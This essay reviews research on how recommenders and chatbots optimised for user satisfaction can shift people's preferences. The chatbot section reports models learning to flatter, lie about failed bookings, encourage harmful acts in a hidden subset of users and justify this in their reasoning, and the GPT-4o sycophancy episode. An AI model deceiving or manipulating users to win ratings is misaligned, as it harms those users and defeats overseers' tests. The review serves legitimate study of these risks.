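They describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u*ₜ, a list of numbers that might represent how much the user likes humour, politics or slow pacing. An item *x*ₜ is a list of the same length, and its value to the user is *u*ₜ·*x*ₜ, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Nobody can observe *u*ₜ directly. The recommender's records contain only the short list of items it offered and the item the user picked. The researchers therefore assume that the more a user values an item, the more likely the user is to pick it.

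They then train a neural network on past records. At each step the network guesses the user's current preferences, the rule uses that guess to predict the next choice, and training corrects the network based on what the user actually chose. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it offer items to this model of the user, draw a choice from the model's predictions, add that choice to the history and repeat. This forecasts how tastes would change under a recommender that no real person has used yet.

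A forecast doesn't tell the designers whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes and instead name a few "safe shifts", paths they are willing to trust, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One safe path is for tastes to stay as they were at the start. Another is the path tastes would follow if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. They call this the natural preference shift. The distance from a safe path is

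D(*u*^π, *u*^safe) = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ^π − *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ^safe]

Here π is the recommender's rule for choosing what to offer, *x*ₜ is the item the user picks, *u*ₜ^π and *u*ₜ^safe are the user's tastes under that recommender and on the safe path, and E is an average over chance. D is the part of the user's enjoyment that depends on their tastes having left the safe path. In the ten-round example, with unchanged tastes as the safe path, D is 9.3 − 3.0 = 6.3 for steering and 0 for demanding items.

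To penalise such shifts, the researchers value the same items by the user's current tastes, original tastes and natural tastes, and train the recommender on the sum. If the ten-round user's tastes wouldn't have changed naturally, steering scores 9.3 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 15.3 and recommending demanding items scores 18.0, so the recommender no longer steers. With only one of the two extra terms, steering would still score higher, at 12.3 to 12.0, so the weights on the penalty can decide whether the recommender steers.

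All the results come from simulation. The simulated users began with similar tastes. The researchers deliberately created an incentive for manipulation by making users with certain other tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could score higher by shifting people toward those tastes.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
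| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the sum, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so its lead is unsurprising, and the separate columns are more informative. The long-horizon recommender did best by users' tastes at the time, the only one of the three columns that an ordinary engagement figure reflects, but its choices had slightly negative value by users' original tastes. The penalty reduced enjoyment at the time by about 30%, which a firm that earns money from engagement would notice.

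Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers instead used their learned model to train and evaluate an unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the model estimated the recommender's sum at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked that recommender well below the penalised one. A designer could perhaps use such a forecast to choose between two recommenders, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how much harm either would do.

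The method also penalises a recommender for good changes. Someone who discovers opera through a recommendation, for example, has left both safe paths. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes penalise a harmless system, because they would rather be too cautious.

### Which version of the person should count

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues takes up the question that safe shifts leave open. In its first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she asks it for fast food. Should the assistant obey the earlier Alice or the later one? The question is harder if the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction and so spent the intervening months soothing her worries about her health. Alice would then be truly content, though her earlier self might have been horrified by the change.

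In the paper's notation, a person's judgements follow a reward function R_θ, where θ stands for everything that affects how they judge things at that moment, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. The AI's actions can change θ. The same outcome can therefore have several values, and somebody has to decide whose judgement to use. Two further examples are useful for testing the options:

- Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and his first exposure to one scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one scores +100. From the third exposure on, the total is positive.
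- Derek, whom the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he was a poet he would hate it.

The researchers compare eight objectives and find a case in which each goes wrong.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
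| Final | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | Influences Bob even if there is only one round |
| Initial | The person at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the AI | Makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
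| Myopic | The person now, for this round only | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | One version that the designers consider correct | Designers must pick a version, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Allows the AI to do nothing for Bob |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time objective, and the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles the final objective. Judging by people's initial preferences can lock them into their old views, even though it seems safer. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same problem for recommenders that rely on a fixed model of a user's tastes, which would keep showing hardly any political content to someone who became interested in politics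 for their own reasons.

There may be no better formula, because the scores alone don't determine whether the influence is good. If the soothing clips were piano lessons, with the first scoring 0.3 and later ones 1.0, a teacher who got a reluctant pupil past the first lesson would have done the same thing as the ten-round recommender. Most people would thank the teacher. The difference is in what the pupil can now do, whether they knew what they were agreeing to and whether they are glad afterwards, and the scores don't measure any of these.

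Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that designers should regulate how AI systems change people's preferences instead of looking for a fixed set to satisfy. Among other things, they want changes that people endorse on reflection and that leave people more capable. They also divide preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and broad values. The 0.6 and the 0.3 in the ten-round example measure only momentary wants. Someone could come to love soothing clips while still wanting to be the kind of person who watches documentaries, and that conflict would be a useful warning sign. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people also have preferences about how others may change their preferences.

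### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot directly on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used four settings:

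- Therapy: users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for support. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Booking: the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of it.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
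- Politics: the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Most of this is flattery or deception within a single reply. The advice setting most resembles the ten-round example, because the chatbot gained in the second turn from what it persuaded the user to do in the first. The researchers call that setup unrealistic.

In a variant of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A city that spot-checked a few dozen conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

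The attempts to fix the problem are especially relevant to pacification. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, and in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. It couldn't supply the ticket and no longer pretended to, so it could get a good rating only by making the user want the ticket less. A housing assistant that can't order repairs and isn't allowed to lie about them is in much the same position.

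Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not reveal the problem. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

These experiments involved no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is about three times the size of the Llama model, behaved similarly, but all these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

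Training on whole conversations has since become more practical. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues used records of real conversations to train simulated users that privately rate the assistant after every turn. These ratings worked as well as a separate judge model's scores as a reward for training assistants over many turns, and needed less than half the computing power. The aim is to make assistants better at long conversations, but the method also reduces the computing power needed to maximise a user's running score, the quantity that rewards steering in the ten-round example.

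However, simulated users may be poor stand-ins for real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that simulated users were far more sycophantic than people. When a real person or the model became more sycophantic, the other tended to do the same, but a model became less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so. A firm that tested its assistant only on simulated users could therefore miss the escalation that happens with real ones.

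Some evidence from real people now suggests that using an AI changes what they want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), about 980 people used an AI every day for a month. The share who would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned to other topics it hardly changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%, so the overall change probably came from the personal conversations and not just from a month of using AI. The overall effect was small, and some participants may have learned that the AI was good at these conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a less welcome change, in how people experience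 interacting with other people. Neither finding depends on a system having learned to cause the shift, but training that rewarded an assistant for high scores over months would create an incentive to make it larger.

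## Recommender systems ranked by user satisfaction

For years, social media companies have asked users how they feel about individual posts and used the answers to decide what to show next. Their feeds are a real-world test of satisfaction as a target, but an imperfect one, because most still depend mainly on engagement. Engagement covers anything a user does with a post, such as clicking, commenting or watching to the end.

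### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens an app, the software collects candidate posts and predicts how likely this person is to comment on each one, share it, watch it through and so on. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(comment) + *w*₂ × P(watch to the end) + …

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It reports that a sum like this is usually the core of a ranking system, often with hundreds of adjustments added.

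Predicted satisfaction is one more term in the ranking score. The company surveys a small random sample of users about particular posts, trains a model to predict their answers, and applies the model to all users, including those it never surveyed. Suppose a comment has a weight of 5 and watching to the end has a weight of 1. The last three columns show each video's score when the survey term has a weight of 0, 1 or 2.

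| Video | P(comment) | P(watch to the end) | P("worth my time") | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians shouting | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Mending a bicycle wheel | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 1.85 |

The shouting match ranks first until the survey weight exceeds about 1.1, so a company can truthfully say it ranks by satisfaction even if the survey term has little effect on the ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms often want the weights that maximise retention (whether users keep coming back) but have no agreed way to find them.

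Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers, largely from the main ranking model's existing predictions. The system then modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The improvement in ratings was to be expected, because the model had learned to predict answers to the same survey question, and Meta reports no figures on how users' lives were going.

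### Who answers, and what the model makes of it

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that users of a large Google recommender answered about 2% of the satisfaction surveys they saw, and that satisfied users were more likely to answer.

Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 people who liked a video and 1,000 who didn't. If 3% of those who liked it reply and 1% of those who didn't, the platform receives 30 positive answers and 10 negative ones. It would conclude that 75% of viewers were satisfied, when the true figure is 50%. The Google researchers correct for this by dividing each answer by the probability that the person would reply. The positive answers then count as 30 / 0.03 = 1,000 and the negative ones as 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, which gives the true figure of 50%.

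The 3% and the 1% are hard to estimate because nobody knows how satisfied the silent users were. The Google model estimates the chance of a reply from data about the user, the item and the moment. If unhappy users stay silent for reasons those data don't capture, the bias remains. The researchers also cap the weights to keep the estimates stable, and accept that this leaves some bias. In a live test, the correction still reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The drop was largest among people who rarely answer surveys, while unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among those who answer most. *USM* (2024) describes another system that models who submits a survey, and reports that complaints of inappropriate content in surveys fell by 3.53% in live tests.

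No reweighting can recover people who have closed their accounts, because the Google surveys ask about items from a user's recent history.

The predictions are also rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. Meta's newer model does better than the rule of thumb it replaced, but when it labels a video a match for someone's interests, it is right only 63.2% of the time. A feed shows only the few top-ranked items from perhaps thousands of candidates, and overrated items collect at the top of a noisy ranking. These prediction errors are the discrepancy *ξ* from the Goodhart model, and they occur even when nobody tries to game the survey.

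### Beyond clicks

In 2012, YouTube took an early step away from clicks by also rewarding watch time. It later added satisfaction surveys and a model that predicts how users who weren't surveyed would have answered. Five-point scales worked poorly because, according to several workshop participants, users rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5. One YouTube survey therefore offered one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

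Facebook asked users whether posts were "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by their predicted answers cut views of misinformation by 12%, an improvement that ranking by engagement alone would not have produced.

Facebook's larger experiment began in 2018, when it rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and replies between people. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop, notes that Facebook framed its research on these interactions in terms of wellbeing. Facebook then surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. In another test that year, the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%. By 2021 the company had stopped using predicted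 comments and shares, which the new feed had treated as meaningful, to boost political posts.

Short tests can mislead in either direction. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown within three months. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users. They were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

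The choice of survey question also matters a great deal, and companies have their own reasons for choosing one. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions by how well the answers predicted whether a user would return the next day. The study's model was right 78% of the time without any survey. Adding "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%, and asking about interests raised it to 78.2%. Asking how likely people were to return to the platform for similar posts raised it to 83%.

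The researchers then added that last question to the ranking of a live video feed for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%, so users seem to have got a somewhat better feed. Bakhshi and colleagues present this as a natural alignment between users' experience and the platform's growth. But a question about returning can't measure the value of a video that teaches someone to mend a wheel and sends them outside to do it. A company that picks its survey question by what predicts return visits is still optimising for return visits, though with better information.

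### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw all the tweets in random order and rated how angry or happy each author was, how each tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

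The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations. (One standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a single rating and the average, and 0.2 counts as small.)

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
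| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier political tweets that people said they wanted less. Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. It also made readers slightly happier (+0.12), so it seems to have heightened emotions generally, not just bad ones.

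Milli and colleagues then built a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

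A person reading this feed would feel better but learn less about why others disagree with them. This finding may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which were included because they had scored well on engagement. A platform with millions of posts could look for civil ones from the other side. Stated preferences also left some room for a better feed, but finding it required a second goal. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed had much less hostility to the other side and no extra tilt towards the reader's own.

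### Whether less anger is a gain

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* that reordering a feed can raise or lower people's hostility to the other political party. Their experiment included 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A larger experiment has since tested whether the effect lasts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Each person got either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. Some moved constructive posts up or moved insults and outrage down, one added news from reliable sources, and others replaced political posts with ones that cut across party lines.

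On average, the new feeds reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point warmth scale, equivalent to about two and a half years of its recent growth in the United States. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. They spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so making a feed less divisive does not necessarily reduce use of a platform.

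However, users liked the new feeds slightly less. An index of good experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, and by 0.068 for the feed with added news. That feed was also one of the two that most clearly reduced hostility, but a company that ranked by satisfaction alone would have rejected it. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, and none on news knowledge even among people with extra news in their feeds.

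Lower hostility is probably good in itself. Disliking half the country does little to get anything fixed, and the trial also found a small rise in people's trust in others in general. But software may not distinguish well between anger at a bad situation and hatred of a political party. One feed's classifier marked posts down for "moral outrage" and "alienation" as well as for insults. It could easily mark down a tenant's furious post about a council that has ignored a damp wall for a year on both of the first two counts. Another feed looked for political posts that average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable, and a complaint from a small minority might fail that test. Earlier generations of tenants had to find other angry tenants before they could organise, and a calmer feed could make that harder.

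Experiments in which people leave social media come closer to testing whether being calmer makes people less politically driven. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. According to Partnership on AI's summary, participants' wellbeing rose slightly and their polarisation fell slightly. They also knew less about the news.

Allcott and a larger team later ran a six-week version on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 American election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by about 0.04. Both groups participated less in politics, mainly online, but turnout hardly changed. This time leaving Facebook had no clear effect on an overall measure of political knowledge.

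People who leave a platform seem to gain a little contentment and lose a little political activity. How much that loss matters depends on what online activity achieves. An index of participation doesn't distinguish between sharing a post about a candidate, which may achieve nothing, and a petition about housing, which sometimes gets a repair done. Leaving a platform is also very different from using a calmer one, where the petition would still be available if the ranking let people see it.

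### Familiar tastes and new ones

Even a feed that made people happy without dulling their politics might narrow what they become interested in. *The Dilemma Between Euphoria and Freedom in Recommendation Algorithms* (Brusseau, 2025) contrasts two kinds of recommender. One finds a user's core preferences and keeps offering things similar to what has already satisfied them. This feels perfectly convenient, and in a sense authentic, since the feed reflects who the person already is. The other promotes unfamiliar interests, on the view that people have no fixed, authentic self, and offers them the freedom to become someone else.

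Satisfaction and novelty may conflict less than the contrast suggests. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* reports a simulation in which a less accurate recommender produced more satisfaction in the long run, because its mistakes exposed users to unfamiliar things and gave them a rest from their favourites. A platform that measured satisfaction over years might therefore choose novelty just to keep users satisfied. The simulation assumed that users get bored, so this depends on how quickly real people tire of what they like.

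Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can frustrate people's desires about what to want, as when someone who means to watch less celebrity gossip keeps getting more of it, but that they can also help people understand themselves. A familiar feed may therefore support a person's freedom to examine their own aims, if it shows them a taste they hadn't noticed and lets them decide what to do about it.

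A recommender that deliberately provokes new interests causes an induced preference shift, which the penalties tested in simulation would discourage. If the company alone chooses those interests, users gain more varied tastes but no more control. Adding optional controls does little, because in practice most people's options are the ones the default makes easy. Companies at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only one or two per cent of users ever adjust a control. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on themselves. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

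Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question the justification for recommenders in general. The usual justification is that recommenders estimate what people prefer and give it to them, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are connected, and that it relies on old economic theories that research in behavioural science and philosophy has since contradicted.

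People's choices show that a recommender benefits them only if those choices reveal their preferences and satisfying those preferences makes their lives better. The Twitter experiment is good evidence against the first assumption, at least for political posts, because people spent time on a feed whose political tweets they said they didn't want. Surveys partly fix this by asking people what they want, but they don't test the second assumption, since someone can sincerely want a feed that is bad for them. And if the feed has shaped what people want, their high ratings are partly a result of the feed. This doesn't prove that recommenders make people worse off, but it does mean that a platform can't establish a benefit just by pointing to satisfied users.

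### The search for pacified users

No published platform experiment shows pacification. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Engagement ranking on Twitter made people angrier, which is closer to the opposite of pacification. People who deactivated Facebook became a little more content and a little less active in politics, but they knew what they were agreeing to and did so without being persuaded by an algorithm.

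The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences comes closest to a warning about ranking by satisfaction. It raised mood partly by removing disagreement, and a platform that trained on such preferences for years might narrow what its users know without any of them complaining. But the researchers only simulated the feed from ratings of tweets, and nobody actually used it.

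The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most experiments would miss a small effect. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations reliably, a simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group, though surveying the same people before and after reduces that number. If one standard deviation of life satisfaction is about 2 points, an effect of that size is 0.1 points per person, or £1.3 billion a year for a million adults at the Treasury's rate. A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. And because the comparison groups live in the same society, with the same journalists and friends who have adapted to the platforms, comparing them would miss any effects they share.

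The platforms could find out more. Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed in 2016, and Facebook has kept groups of users separate for two years or longer. A company could ask such users, and a matching group with the ordinary feed, whether they had voted, complained to a landlord, learned something difficult or changed jobs in the past year. It could also ask new users what they want from their feed when they join, and later show them their answer alongside what they watched.

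## Chatbots and companions judged by how users feel

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes every reply itself. Training it on users' ratings can therefore change its advice, its tone and how readily it agrees with people. Many of those ratings come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside the replies.

### How a rating becomes a reward

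OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a general language model, train it on examples of ideal replies and then apply reinforcement learning to the replies it writes. The reward combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

No user has rated the replies a model writes during training, so developers have to predict what people would think of them. They commonly do this by training a second model, called a preference model, as *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes. The preference model learns from people's past judgements which replies they tend to prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward.

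Suppose the tenant with the damp wall asks the city's assistant what to do. One reply explains how to make a complaint, which will take weeks. The other says that damp is normal and that the tenant is coping well. The main reward signal scores the complaint reply 0.8 and the soothing one 0.5, but their predicted thumbs-up ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If these ratings make up a quarter of the reward, the complaint reply wins by 0.725 to 0.60. Suppose another team then adds a signal, also weighted at a quarter, that happens to favour agreeable replies just as strongly. The main signal now makes up only half of the reward, and the soothing reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong, because the complaint reply still wins when only one of the two signals is added.

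### The GPT-4o update

Something like this may have happened to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI released an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

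Most of OpenAI's tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the new version because users had responded well.

The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

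More accurate ratings wouldn't have prevented this, because the people in the test did like the model. Yet user feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem, perhaps because people tired of the flattery over a weekend or because far more people were using the model by then. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce the reward for one-off flattery, but a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what people want, as it did with the ten-round recommender.

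The episode is weak evidence about pacification, because it lasted only a few days and a chatbot that fuels anger and urges impulsive action does not obviously make users docile.

### Conversations that weaken people's judgement

Sharma and colleagues studied a wider range of effects, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause these harms. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one rated the potential for harm in the rest as none,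 mild, moderate or severe.

Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the research:

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user lets the chatbot make many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

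The most common severe kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind.

Users asked the chatbot whether they were in the wrong, what they should do or what to write, and mostly accepted the answer. The chatbot usually wasn't pushing them in any direction. Some asked for word-for-word messages to send to people they were attracted to, then returned for the next message. Some who had sent such messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

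These rates are rough. The classifier was within one severity level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked at one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anything that built up over months.

Their definition differs from pacification in two ways. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values. And someone with very few options can still count as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. For example, a tenant who knows that the transfer list has closed and makes the best of it would not count as disempowered.

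### What the thumbs-up ratings showed

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations in general.

The results changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings fell well below average if users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but stayed above average if users had come to believe something false and acted on it.

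This difference is the most useful result for anyone who plans to reward an assistant for good ratings, because ratings can correct mistakes that users discover but may reward those they never notice. Someone who damages a friendship by sending a message the chatbot wrote can come back and press thumbs-down. A tenant who wrongly believes that the landlord has no duty to fix the damp doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

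The ratings come only from people who chose to press a button, so they don't measure how everyone else felt. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to give a rating when a conversation stands out as helpful or problematic. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who has just talked about a break-up may be grateful for almost any answer. But the pattern held within different subject areas, which makes it less likely that topic explains it.

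Trends in these ratings are even harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model cuts those complaints to 150, the potentially disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though there are still only 50 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues mention this kind of shift as one possible explanation but can't say what caused the increase.

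### Whether a preference model would reward the same replies

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would favour disempowering replies. They used Claude to write 360 conversations designed to provoke such replies, including ones where a user begs the chatbot to make a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model chose among them. Choosing the best of 32 replies selects more strongly for what the preference model favours than choosing the best of two. If it favoured disempowering replies, their share among the chosen replies should therefore have grown with the number available.

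With a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the share hardly changed. That is less worrying than the result with raw thumbs-up ratings, but a reward that doesn't penalise disempowerment won't correct a chatbot that already disempowers users.

The test may have partly measured tone. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their situation best, and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the directive reply 0.838 and the gentler one −0.139. Telling a hungry person to eat seems unlikely to do much harm. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently because one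 included a phrase like "you know best".

### Two weeks without an assistant

None of this shows what using a chatbot does to people over time. To find out, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services. The one-day group was the control, so people in both groups had agreed to give up AI for a time.

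The table shows the effect of the longer break in standard deviations.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | – |
| Feeling competent | No clear effect | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | No clear effect | +0.18 |
| Emotional state | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People who stopped using AI became less lonely and saw more people, but their mood didn't clearly improve. A city that asked residents only how happy they felt yesterday would probably have missed both changes.

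Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not company. Without it, some asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. In written comments, 7.7% of the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general. The researchers suggest that practical requests often lead to social contact. For example, a tenant who asks a neighbour how to complain about damp may learn that the neighbour has damp too, and they could then complain together, whereas an assistant would give the same instructions without bringing them together.

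Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among heavy daily users. Working time didn't change noticeably, so the extra contact doesn't seem to have taken time from work.

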